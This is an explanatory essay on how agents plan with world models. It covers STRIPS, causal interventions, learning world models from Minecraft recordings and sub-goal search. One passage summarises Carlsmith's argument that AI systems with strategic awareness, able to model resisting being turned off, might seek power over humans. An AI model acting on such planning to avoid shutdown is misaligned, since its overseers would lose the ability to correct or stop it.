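# How agents plan with a model of the world, and why planning needs both knowledge and action

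## What a plan is and what an agent needs to make one

Planning means choosing actions by working out what each would cause and finding a sequence that reaches a goal. People plan when they arrange a journey, and for more than half a century engineers have been writing programs that plan. Researchers study planning in artificial intelligence, robotics, psychology and decision theory. In all these fields, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a rat, a robot or a computer program.

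At nine o'clock, a driver sets out to plan how to get a box of medicine from a depot to a clinic by noon. The driver can go east for an hour to a bridge, then another half hour to the clinic, arriving at 10:30. The bridge sometimes closes, and the driver estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is open today. The other route is an hour's drive west to a ferry that leaves soon after ten and gets the van to the clinic at 11:45. The driver estimates a 90 per cent chance of finding room on board. The bridge and the ferry landing are two hours apart, so if the driver tries one and fails, the medicine will not arrive until the afternoon.

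A *state* describes everything about the situation that matters to the task at one moment. Here it includes the time, the van's position, whether the medicine is on board, whether the bridge is open and whether the ferry has room, but not the van's colour. An *action* is something the driver can do that may change the state, such as driving to the landing. The *goal* is a condition that a state may or may not meet, here that the medicine is at the clinic by noon.

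The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), is the true probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. If the van stands before an open bridge at ten, the action "cross and drive on" leads with a probability close to 1 to the state "at the clinic at 10:30". The driver can't look this function up and relies instead on a *world model*, which is whatever an agent uses to predict which state follows when it takes a given action in a given state. A world model can be a map and a timetable, memory, a list of logical formulas or the trained weights of a neural network. Unlike a transition probability, the 80 per cent measures the driver's uncertainty about the present state, because at nine o'clock the bridge is already either open or shut.

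A *plan* is a sequence of actions, with branches where needed, that an agent chooses because it predicts the sequence will reach a goal. "Drive west, board the ferry, drive to the clinic" is a plan. "Drive east; if the barrier is up, cross; if it is down, turn back for a later ferry" is a plan with a branch. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, whether or not it is based on a prediction. "Always take the bridge, and wait if it is shut" is a policy, and so is a binder of instructions that a dispatcher worked out in advance for every case.

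To make the delivery, the driver needs a model of what actions cause, a way to search through possible plans, a standard for judging outcomes, and the means to act. Without the model, or even just the knowledge that bridges close, the driver will confidently head east, and skill at comparing routes won't prevent the mistake. The driver also needs to search, because someone can know every road and sailing time without having worked out that the van must turn west immediately to catch the ferry. Searching is quick with two routes, but the number of possible sequences grows very fast as plans get longer. Even with a perfect plan, a dispatcher can't make the delivery without a van.

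Which route is better depends on how the driver values the outcomes. If all that matters is arriving by noon, the ferry is better, because its chance of doing so is 0.9 and the bridge's is 0.8. But suppose the patients do better the sooner the medicine comes, so that arrival at 10:30 has a value of 1, arrival in the afternoon has a value of 0, and arrival at 11:45 has some value u in between. The bridge is then worth 0.8 on average and the ferry 0.9u, so the bridge is better whenever u is below 8/9. To choose, the driver needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a website about the theory of advanced AI, argues more generally that because forecasts are usually uncertain, a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and not just an order of preference.

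### Plans and habits

An agent that acts from habit repeats what worked before, while an agent that plans relies on a prediction of what will work now. Under ordinary conditions, the two look alike. If a driver has taken the same bridge every Tuesday for a year and takes it again today, an observer can't tell whether the driver is following a habit or a plan.

Arbital gives the example of a program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement, a form of trial and error in which success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The program may have no model of what would happen if the paddle moved to a given spot, and may just repeat the moves that won last time. A rat that has learned a maze may likewise just repeat a series of turns that once led to food. Both succeed as long as the game or maze stays the same. Natural selection also works without a model of the future. It has shaped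 whole organisms around reproduction, but human DNA did not adjust when people started to use birth control.

Psychologists tell a habit from a plan by changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether behaviour changes with it, an experiment called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill, and watch whether it keeps pressing. If the animal was pressing because it expected that food, it should stop. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, name such studies as the main evidence, in humans and rodents, for a difference between planned, goal-directed behaviour and inflexible habits that a stimulus triggers automatically. The same animal can move from planning to habit with more training. After a little training, rats work less for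 food that has lost its appeal, but after a lot of training they may keep working for it.

The line between planning and reflex is less sharp than it looks in the experiment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses planning a trip from New York to San Francisco as his model case of planning, and contrasts it with the reflex of pulling one's hand off a hot stove. He cautions that all complex thought, including trip-planning, consists of many simple if-then steps. Finding simple rules inside a system therefore does not show that the system fails to plan. Whether it plans depends on how closely the whole system resembles the trip-planner, which is a matter of degree.

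### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early account of why a model is useful. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that thought predicts events by imitating them. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back, as when building a bridge from a design. Machines could already do something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell as the tide would. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates.

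The advantage is mostly lower cost. Testing a ship's design on a small model in a tank is cheaper than testing it on a liner, and it is even cheaper to reject a weak bridge in thought than to send a train over it. Craik argued that an organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. Such a model is useful for planning because it includes the organism's own actions. Kelvin's machine forecast tides that did not depend on what anyone did, but a planner has to forecast what will happen after each action it could take. Craik also recognized that a model is bound to break down somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates.

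Fifteen years later the computer scientist John McCarthy tried to write such reasoning down in a form that a machine could use. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he had presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in late 1958, described a program he called the advice taker, which did not yet exist. His example is a man who sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The premises state where things are (`at(I, desk)`, `at(car, home)`), where one can walk and where one can drive, and what is wanted: `want(at(I, airport))`. The central term is `canachult(x, y, z)`, which means that in a situation where x holds, the agent can take action y, and y ultimately brings about z. A further rule joins two such facts into one:

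`canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v)`

Here `prog(y, u)` means "do y, then u". If walking takes the man from his desk to his car, and driving takes him from his car to the airport, then walking followed by driving takes him from his desk to the airport. The program uses this and what he wants to derive a command to take the first step, `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

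McCarthy argued that a machine should work out that one can drive from home to the airport, rather than store it as a fact. Storing every such fact for a county with n known places would take n(n−1)/2 sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places. He noted that people plainly do not memorize all of these. They remember a few general rules and combine them when needed.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the argument ignored time, even though the right plan depends on when the man has to be at the airport and how fast his car is. His main objection was about how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few relevant to this trip. McCarthy granted that a practical system would need a far more complex model, but said the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties. He also pointed out that the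 intended conclusion was the command to walk to the car, not the statement that the man is at the airport, since deduction alone cannot get him there.

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a working planner for a robot, developed at the Stanford Research Institute. The program starts with a goal, a model of the world written as logical formulas, and a set of operators, each of which stands for something the robot can do. Every operator has a *precondition*, which must hold before the robot can take the action, and an *effect*, which lists the statements to delete from the model and the statements to add. To push object k from m to n, for example, the robot and k must both be at m. The program deletes the statements that they are at m and adds that they are at n. Similarly, to cross the bridge, the van must be at the near end and the bridge must be open. The effect would delete the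 statement that the van is at the near end and add that it is at the far end.

Whatever the lists leave out stays as it was, so the planner doesn't need a separate rule for each thing an action leaves unchanged. In a technical note also titled *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that an earlier system by Cordell Green did need such rules, written as explicit axioms, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

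When the goal does not yet hold, STRIPS looks for an operator that would help bring it about and takes that operator's precondition as a *sub-goal*, an intermediate state that the agent seeks because it makes the final goal reachable. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light whose switch was too high for it to reach. The program found a plan of six steps: go to a box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it again, and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, and Fikes and Nilsson call the solution non-optimal. The plan was correct in the model, but a footnote says that the actual robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches. Fikes and Nilsson deliberately separated the operators, which change the model during planning, from the routines that move the robot.

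Some of Fikes and Nilsson's colleagues thought the work unnecessary, since a programmer could write the longer procedures by hand. The two replied that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite, and that a robot given a task just outside its stock has to chain together the procedures it already has. They did not claim that chaining would extend the robot's abilities very far, because the search becomes too large to succeed if a task lies too far beyond what the robot can already do.

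### Planning in arguments about advanced AI

STRIPS planned how to move boxes around a few rooms, but writers on the risks of advanced AI have in mind a planner whose model covers much more of the world. Arbital calls reasoning *consequentialist* when an agent chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This is also called means-end reasoning. One method is backward chaining, in which the agent starts from the desired outcome, asks what could bring it about, and repeats the question until it reaches something it can do now. A chess program reasons this way only about the board, while people can follow a chain of causes from one domain into another. For example, a person might choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to help win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital calls this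 ability *cross-domain consequentialism* and counts it among the critical aspects of human intelligence. An AI that could learn many domains and reason across them would begin to plan about the real world as a whole.

In a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith says that a system engages in *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The system can use any algorithm, as long as this description fits well enough to predict its behaviour. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets the definition, as does MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it produces the plan in order to choose actions that serve its own objectives.

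A system that plans in this sense also has *strategic awareness* if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go. Planning and strategic awareness are both conditions in Carlsmith's argument that some future systems might seek power over humans, though people disagree about how much power better planning would bring.

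Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be lethal, make a different division. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, divides the work of intelligence into *predicting*, or anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, or bringing about some outcomes rather than others. The driver's world model belongs to predicting, and the driver's other needs belong to steering.

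*If Anyone Builds It* separates prediction from steering because there is an objective way to score a prediction but not a destination. The scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the driver, who believes that the bridge is open with probability 0.8, earns points equal to the probability he gave to whatever turns out true. If he honestly reports 0.8, he earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. If he claims to be certain, he earns 0.8, so the rule rewards him for overstating his confidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because the honest report averages about −0.5 in natural logarithms, while the claim of certainty receives an infinite penalty the first time the bridge is shut. Under such a rule, good predictors who start from the same information tend towards the same answers. But two drivers with identical knowledge of the roads may be equally good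 at steering even if one is going to the clinic and the other to the beach, which is why the book describes the destination as a free parameter.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that prediction and steering can be cleanly separated inside a real mind or machine. Someone who wants to predict the physical world well often has to steer too, by designing an experiment, building the apparatus and changing the plan partway through when the magnets turn out to be too weak.

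## Learning what actions cause

Suppose the driver stops guessing and opens the depot's log of 200 earlier trips. Of the 100 vans that took the bridge, 84 reached the clinic on time. Of the 100 that took the ferry, 62 did. The bridge looks better by a wide margin, until the driver sorts the same trips by weather:

| | Bridge | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry days | 81 of 90 on time (90%) | 8 of 10 on time (80%) |
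| Flood days | 3 of 10 on time (30%) | 54 of 90 on time (60%) |
| All days | 84 of 100 on time (84%) | 62 of 100 on time (62%) |

The bridge does somewhat better on dry days, and the ferry does far better on flood days. The earlier drivers checked the river before setting out, and most chose the ferry when the water was high. As a result, nine in ten bridge trips were on dry days, when either route usually works, and nine in ten ferry trips were on flood days.

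Suppose the driver has to choose without knowing whether the river is dry or flooded. If dry and flood days are equally common, the bridge gets the van there on time with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the ferry with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the driver should take the ferry.

### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, gives the two calculations different notation. P(on time | bridge) is the probability of arriving on time, given that someone sees a van take the bridge. P(on time | do(bridge)) is the probability of arriving on time if someone sets the route to the bridge, whatever the weather. The *do-operator* marks an *intervention*, in which an agent sets a variable by its own action instead of observing the value it happens to have. For the bridge, the two work out as follows, where w stands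 for the weather:

```
P(on time | bridge)     = Σ P(on time | bridge, w) × P(w | bridge)
                        = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84

P(on time | do(bridge)) = Σ P(on time | bridge, w) × P(w)
                        = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60
```

Only the weights differ. Someone can learn that the day is probably dry by seeing one of the earlier vans on the bridge, but not by blindly sending a van there.

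*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the general rule for interventions. The joint probability of all the variables is a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes: P(weather) × P(route | weather) × P(arrival | route, weather). Intervening on the route removes the factor P(route | weather) and sets the route to a fixed value, but leaves the other factors unchanged. The weather is a *confounder*, a common cause of the route and the arrival, and after the intervention it no longer affects the route.

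The driver can't tell from the numbers alone which formula to use. Suppose the table had the same figures, but the log sorted trips by whether the van had a clear run or met a queue, instead of by weather. The weather affected the choice of route, but the route affects whether the van meets a queue. Taking the bridge makes a clear run more likely, which is a reason to take it. If nothing else influenced the earlier drivers' choices, the raw totals are right and the driver should take the bridge. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small model in which reversing one causal arrow changes what an action reveals.

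The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), avoids the problem because the state s includes whether the river is in flood. Once the driver knows whether it is a flood day, the probability of each outcome is the same whether the driver sees an action in the records or takes it. The two probabilities can differ when the people in the records knew something about the state that the learner does not.

### Writing a model down, or finding out by trying

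The oldest way to get a model is for a person who already understands the causes to write it down. In the form that Fikes and Nilsson used for STRIPS, the ferry crossing might look like this:

```
take-ferry(v)
    precondition:  at(v, landing), has-room(ferry)
    delete:        at(v, landing)
    add:           at(v, far-bank)
```

The delete and add lists describe what happens if the agent takes the ferry, so they are a claim about do(take-ferry). The author didn't compute them from a log, so a confounder in the log can't distort them, but the author can make mistakes. If the author describes the medicine with the formula `at(box, landing)`, and neither list mentions the box, then in this model the van crosses the river and the box stays behind. To avoid this, the author has to write `in(box, v)` or mention the box in both lists. The lists also can't represent a 60 per cent chance of success,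 because an action always works if its precondition holds. And someone has to write such lists for every action, which is manageable for taking a ferry but impractical for folding a towel.

An agent can also try actions to find out what they cause. If the driver tosses a coin each morning to pick the route, the choice no longer depends on the river. After enough mornings, the success rates will settle near 60 and 70 per cent, even if nobody records the weather. Learning this way makes some deliveries late.

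In a video game, an agent's failures use up only computing time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent called Dreamer that learned Minecraft from its own trials. In this game, a player gathers materials and makes tools in a randomly generated world, and must complete a long series of tasks to find a diamond. Every Dreamer agent the researchers trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human data. A half-trained robot that tried as many things in a real kitchen would damage the kitchen and probably itself.

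### Learning from recordings

An agent can learn from recordings without suffering the consequences of its own mistakes, but video alone only lets it predict what comes next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes this passive prediction from action-conditioned prediction, which forecasts how the environment responds to a given action. A planner needs action-conditioned prediction, so a passive predictor like Kelvin's tide machine is not enough.

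Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings made by paid players. The recordings include the video and every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. First, a neural network, the world model, learned to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions. The researchers then trained it to imitate the players at 20 tasks and to predict when a task had succeeded. Finally, in what they call imagination training, the agent practised inside the world model. It chose actions, the model generated what would follow, and training made the actions that led to better results more likely. Dreamer 4 does this prediction during training, then plays the real game using the policy it has learned.

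The trip log helps explain two precautions they took. First, the world model doesn't receive the agent's task as input. If it did, it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and then predict a diamond for any agent that wanted one. Second, they trained the world model's predictions on an even sample of the recordings, leaving out the extra clips they had selected because a task succeeded in them. They write that the model would otherwise generate optimistic futures.

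The team tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report that no earlier agent had found diamonds by learning from recordings alone. An imitator they built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of episodes. Practice in the world model therefore improved considerably on imitation, especially at the harder steps. But Dreamer 4 did not work out the order of the steps, because a fixed sequence of prompts led it from one task to the next.

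In a separate test of the world models, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside each one, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, the best of the earlier models. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that the player had never built. It predicted what Minecraft videos usually show next instead of what the player's action had caused.

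Dreamer 4 learned what actions cause from surprisingly few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but only some of the key presses, and compared them with one version that had no key presses and another that had them all. With 100 hours of key presses, the model closed 85 per cent of the gap between those two on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. With ten hours, it closed 53 and 75 per cent. When the key presses came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still closed 76 and 80 per cent of the gap in two other regions, which look quite different and for which it had only video. It seems that such a model mostly has to learn how the world moves, and can then learn from a small sample of key presses which of those movements the player controls.

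In 2026 other groups tried to use even less labelled data. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that Nvidia pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. The model infers a "latent action" from the difference between one moment and the next, and Nvidia then adapts the model to a particular robot. This method has to infer which changes the person caused, and a door that the wind shuts may look much like one that somebody pushed. Pantograph, a robotics company, took a related approach to Minecraft and reports in *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) that its model, pretrained on internet-scale video, can pursue goals that it was first given at test time.

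As a policy improves, it reaches situations that the recorded players seldom reached, which is where a fixed world model fails most often. World-VLA-Loop, a system described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), addresses this by adding the improved policy's own attempts to the world model's training data.

### What passive data can teach

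Ortega and colleagues show how recordings can mislead even a perfect learner. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, a program that predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from recordings of the expert. The recordings leave out what the expert was told, so the model correctly learns that the expert picks each box half the time and always finds the prize.

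When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data contained one. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about a fact that only the expert knew. Similarly, an imitator that learned from the trip log without the weather column would choose the bridge without regard to the weather and then predict an on-time arrival with probability 0.84.

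With repeated choices the error can feed itself. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that knows all this except which arm is best starts with a probability of 20 per cent for each. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall to

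0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8 per cent.

But if the imitator counts its own pull as though the expert had made it, the pull itself becomes evidence for arm 3, and the probability rises to

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) ≈ 33 per cent.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The imitator that treated its pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the one that treated them as interventions came to favour the best arm in all three. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the difference, since even a losing pull can make an arm look better when the imitator treats its own choice as evidence.

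A language model faces the same risk, because it reads back the text it has written. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said twice that the menu is tacos. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites a related case from self-driving cars. Human drivers tend to be braking when the dashboard brake light is on, so a system that imitates them and can see the dashboard learns to brake in response to the light.

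Ortega and colleagues found a solution, but it needs a live expert. During training the agent acts, and the expert then shows what it would have done in the same position. A recording can't do this, because it can't continue from an action that the expert didn't take. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a day when the hidden fact was different, so adding more recordings doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, but they noted that the delusion shrinks when the observations reveal the hidden fact. That may be part of why Dreamer 4 works, since a Minecraft player acts mostly on what is on the screen. However, its model receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it lacks the information behind some actions, such as heading for a cave the player saw ten minutes earlier.

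Pearl argued that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data can never get beyond association, whatever the property. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answer in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data may contain other people's experiments. For example, the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental when read by someone who didn't run the experiment. A learner could pick up the habit of experimenting from such data, then run its own experiments when it has to act.

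One test of the idea used an agent that learned only by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links among them. A programmed expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, worked out the links, and used them to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. At test time it did, and the agent had to discover this through its own interventions and use it to raise E. The agent's reward came close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far. The agent could not succeed at this task when it could only observe at test time.

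Ortega's expert and Lampinen's differ in what they know, and I think this largely settles the apparent conflict.

The expert with the boxes knows the hidden fact from the start, so its actions reveal that fact. The expert with the five variables starts out ignorant and acts only on results that the learner can also see, so its actions carry no extra information and the learner can safely imitate them. Similarly, a trip log would be trustworthy if the earlier drivers had known no more about the river than today's driver does.

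Explanations can help when the data alone are ambiguous. In another of Lampinen's tasks, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the unique features belonged to different objects, and likewise for colour and texture.

Text is full of such explanations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing consists largely of claims about interventions, such as that holding one variable fixed breaks the correlation between two others. Lampinen and colleagues tested the objection that a language model merely recites the causal facts it has read. They gave Chinchilla, a model trained only to predict the next word, four worked examples of experiments in which features such as colour or shape turned out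 to matter, followed by a case in which the answer was texture. Chinchilla could handle the new case only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

These tasks all had only a handful of variables and few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents would do better if they also learned actively. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes another way imitation can fail, which occurs when most people in the data follow up a good first move badly. If most drivers who set out for the ferry dawdle and miss it, a model will correctly predict that setting out tends to end badly. It will then avoid the ferry, even though a driver who kept going would do best.

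*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) is a much larger demonstration of experimenting at test time. Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model tried to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. They wrote 2,783 programs, corrected them when they failed, and shared what they learned. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths, which shows that a general-purpose model can use hundreds of failures to complete a chain of steps. The agents controlled their players through a standard code library, so the result isn't comparable with that of Dreamer 4, which played from pixels with mouse and keyboard. It also doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge came from text and how much from any later training by trial and error.

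### Why changed conditions demand causal knowledge

A driver who knows only correlations can do well for years. If low readings on the depot's barometer go with floods, taking the ferry when the reading is low is a good rule. But suppose somebody knocks the barometer and the needle sticks at low. A driver who understands that the barometer only responds to the weather will ignore it, while one who knows only the correlation will keep taking the ferry through weeks of dry days.

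Richens and Everitt proved a formal version of this intuition. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Interventions can change the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and several can be mixed at random. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

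They prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its choices alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good policies under changed conditions. The results hold for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned parameters.

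The proof uses the points at which the agent's best choice switches, which the trip table can illustrate. Suppose we tell the driver that with probability p someone upstream has shut the sluices, which guarantees a dry day, and that otherwise nobody has interfered with the river. According to the table, the two routes are equally good when the chance of a dry day is 3/4. If a perfect driver switches from the ferry to the bridge at p = 1/2, an onlooker who knows the table but has never seen the river can solve 1/2 + 1/2 × P(dry) = 3/4 and find that half of all days are naturally dry. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole causal model, and demonstrate the method on simulated environments with two hidden variables.

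The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. They show that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, but not whether the agent stores it in any recognizable form. *General agents contain world models* (2025) addresses a related question for agents that pursue many goals. The result also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, because no agent, however strong its incentive, can learn the direction of causation from data that don't determine it.

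For planning, the most important restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables on which its utility depends. The driver example meets this condition because the choice of route doesn't change the weather. But in most plans each action changes the state from which the next one starts, and the theorems don't cover that case. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to it, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which cites a later paper whose title describes such an extension, treats a change in conditions as an unknown intervention on a causal model. The planner assigns probabilities to both the present state and what has changed, so it can choose actions before it knows for certain which of its old knowledge still holds.

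## Chaining actions and setting sub-goals

An agent that can predict what each action causes still has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose the driver must stack three crates in the depot's loading bay in the order of the day's stops, with crate A on crate B and B on crate C. Currently, C is on A, and B is on the floor.

```
start:    C               goal:    A
          A   B                    B
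                                   C
```

The driver's hoist moves one crate at a time. It can't lift a crate that has another on top, and it can set a crate down on the floor or on any crate with nothing on it. Planning researchers have used this puzzle since the early 1970s, with toy blocks instead of crates.

### Searching forward and backward

Forward search starts from the present state and tries every available action. The hoist can put C on the floor, C on B, or B on C. None of these moves produces the goal, so the search tries every move from each of the three resulting states. All ten of these two-move sequences fail too. Of the 31 three-move sequences, exactly one works: C to the floor, B onto C, A onto B.

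Many of the 31 sequences include wasted moves, such as putting C on the floor and then back on A. A program can skip these repeats by keeping a record of the states it has already reached. This helps a great deal here because three crates have only 13 possible arrangements, whereas ten have nearly 59 million.

Backward search, or backward chaining, first looks for an action that could have come last. Here, the last move must put A on B. It can't be putting B on C, because A would already have to be on B, and the hoist can't lift B with A on top. Just before the last move, B must be on C, and both A and B must have nothing on top. These conditions become the new goal.

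The search then looks for an action that would put B on C. Suppose the hoist lifts B from the floor. Before that move, all three crates must be clear, with A and B on the floor. The starting state meets all these conditions except that A isn't clear, because C is on top of it. Moving C to the floor clears A, and the starting state already meets the conditions for that move. In reverse order, these steps form the same plan that forward search found.

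Backward search usually has fewer actions to consider. If fifty other crates stood in the bay, forward search would try moving each of them, while backward search would ignore any crate irrelevant to the goal. But backward search can waste time on conditions that the agent can't reach from the start.

Backward search also needs a model that it can run in reverse. The preconditions and effects in STRIPS allow this, because a program can look up which actions have a wanted effect. A neural network that predicts the next state from a state and an action is hard to run in reverse, so agents that plan with one generally search forward.

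### Why search becomes so expensive

The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step. If it is b and the plan has n steps, there are bⁿ possible sequences. With 10 actions and 12 steps, there are 10¹², or a trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need more than eleven days to check them all. With one more step, it would need nearly four months.

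A lower branching factor helps a lot because the reduction applies at every step. If the agent could rule out half the actions each time, it would have 5¹² sequences to check, or about 244 million, which is roughly 4,000 times fewer.

Sub-goals can shorten the search even more. Suppose the agent knows two intermediate states on the way to the goal, one after four steps and the other after eight. It can search for a way to the first, then from there to the second, and then to the goal. Each search covers only 10⁴ sequences, so the total is 30,000, which the same computer could check in a thirtieth of a second.

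The position of the sub-goals matters. If they came after two steps and four steps, the agent would still face 100 million possible sequences for the remaining eight steps. Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) therefore treats the distance between sub-goals as a basic measure of how hard a problem is.

If sub-goals are never more than four steps apart, doubling the length of the plan only doubles the work. A 24-step plan would mean searching 60,000 sequences instead of 10²⁴. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under certain assumptions about the problem, solving it first in outline and then in detail can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

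Those assumptions are hard to meet. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, explains that the saving occurs only if the smaller problems really are smaller and the agent can solve them without disturbing what it has already achieved.

### When sub-goals fail

The figure of 30,000 also holds only if the agent already knows the right sub-goals. Suppose it has 100 candidates for each of the two sub-goals and has to test all 10,000 pairs. If each pair takes 30,000 sequences, the total rises to 300 million, which is still far below a trillion. With a million candidates for each, there are a trillion pairs, and using sub-goals no longer saves anything. Much of what an expert knows about a field may be which few sub-goals are worth trying.

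The agent must also be able to reach each sub-goal and get from there to the next. Reaching the bridge is easy and looks like progress, but if the bridge is shut, the driver can no longer arrive by noon.

Even sub-goals that the agent can reach may interfere with one another. With the crates, the goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. If the driver achieves them one at a time, starting with A on B, the hoist puts C on the floor and then A on B. It then has to take A off again before it can put B on C, so the plan takes five moves instead of three.

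Starting with B on C is worse. The hoist can do it in one move, but that leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. The driver then has to take the stack apart to reach A, and working on one part of the goal at a time leads to a plan of seven moves. Researchers call this problem the *Sussman anomaly*, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Both orders fail because the right plan switches between the two parts of the goal. The driver has to move C off A, which is a step towards getting A onto B, then put B onto C, and only then put A onto B.

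Later planners avoided the problem by putting off decisions about the order of moves. Such a planner records the moves "A onto B" and "B onto C", along with what each requires. Moving A onto B would cover B, and the hoist can't lift B when it is covered, so "B onto C" must come first. Moving B onto C would cover C, so "C to the floor" must come before that. These constraints leave only the correct order. If two moves didn't interfere, the planner could leave their order open.

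Sometimes no order of sub-goals avoids the interference. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where the natural sub-goals are to put the pieces in place one after another. Every method known at the time had to move some pieces that were already in place. Korf had a program search for *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves that the solver treats as a single move. A sequence may displace finished pieces partway through, as long as it puts them back by the end.

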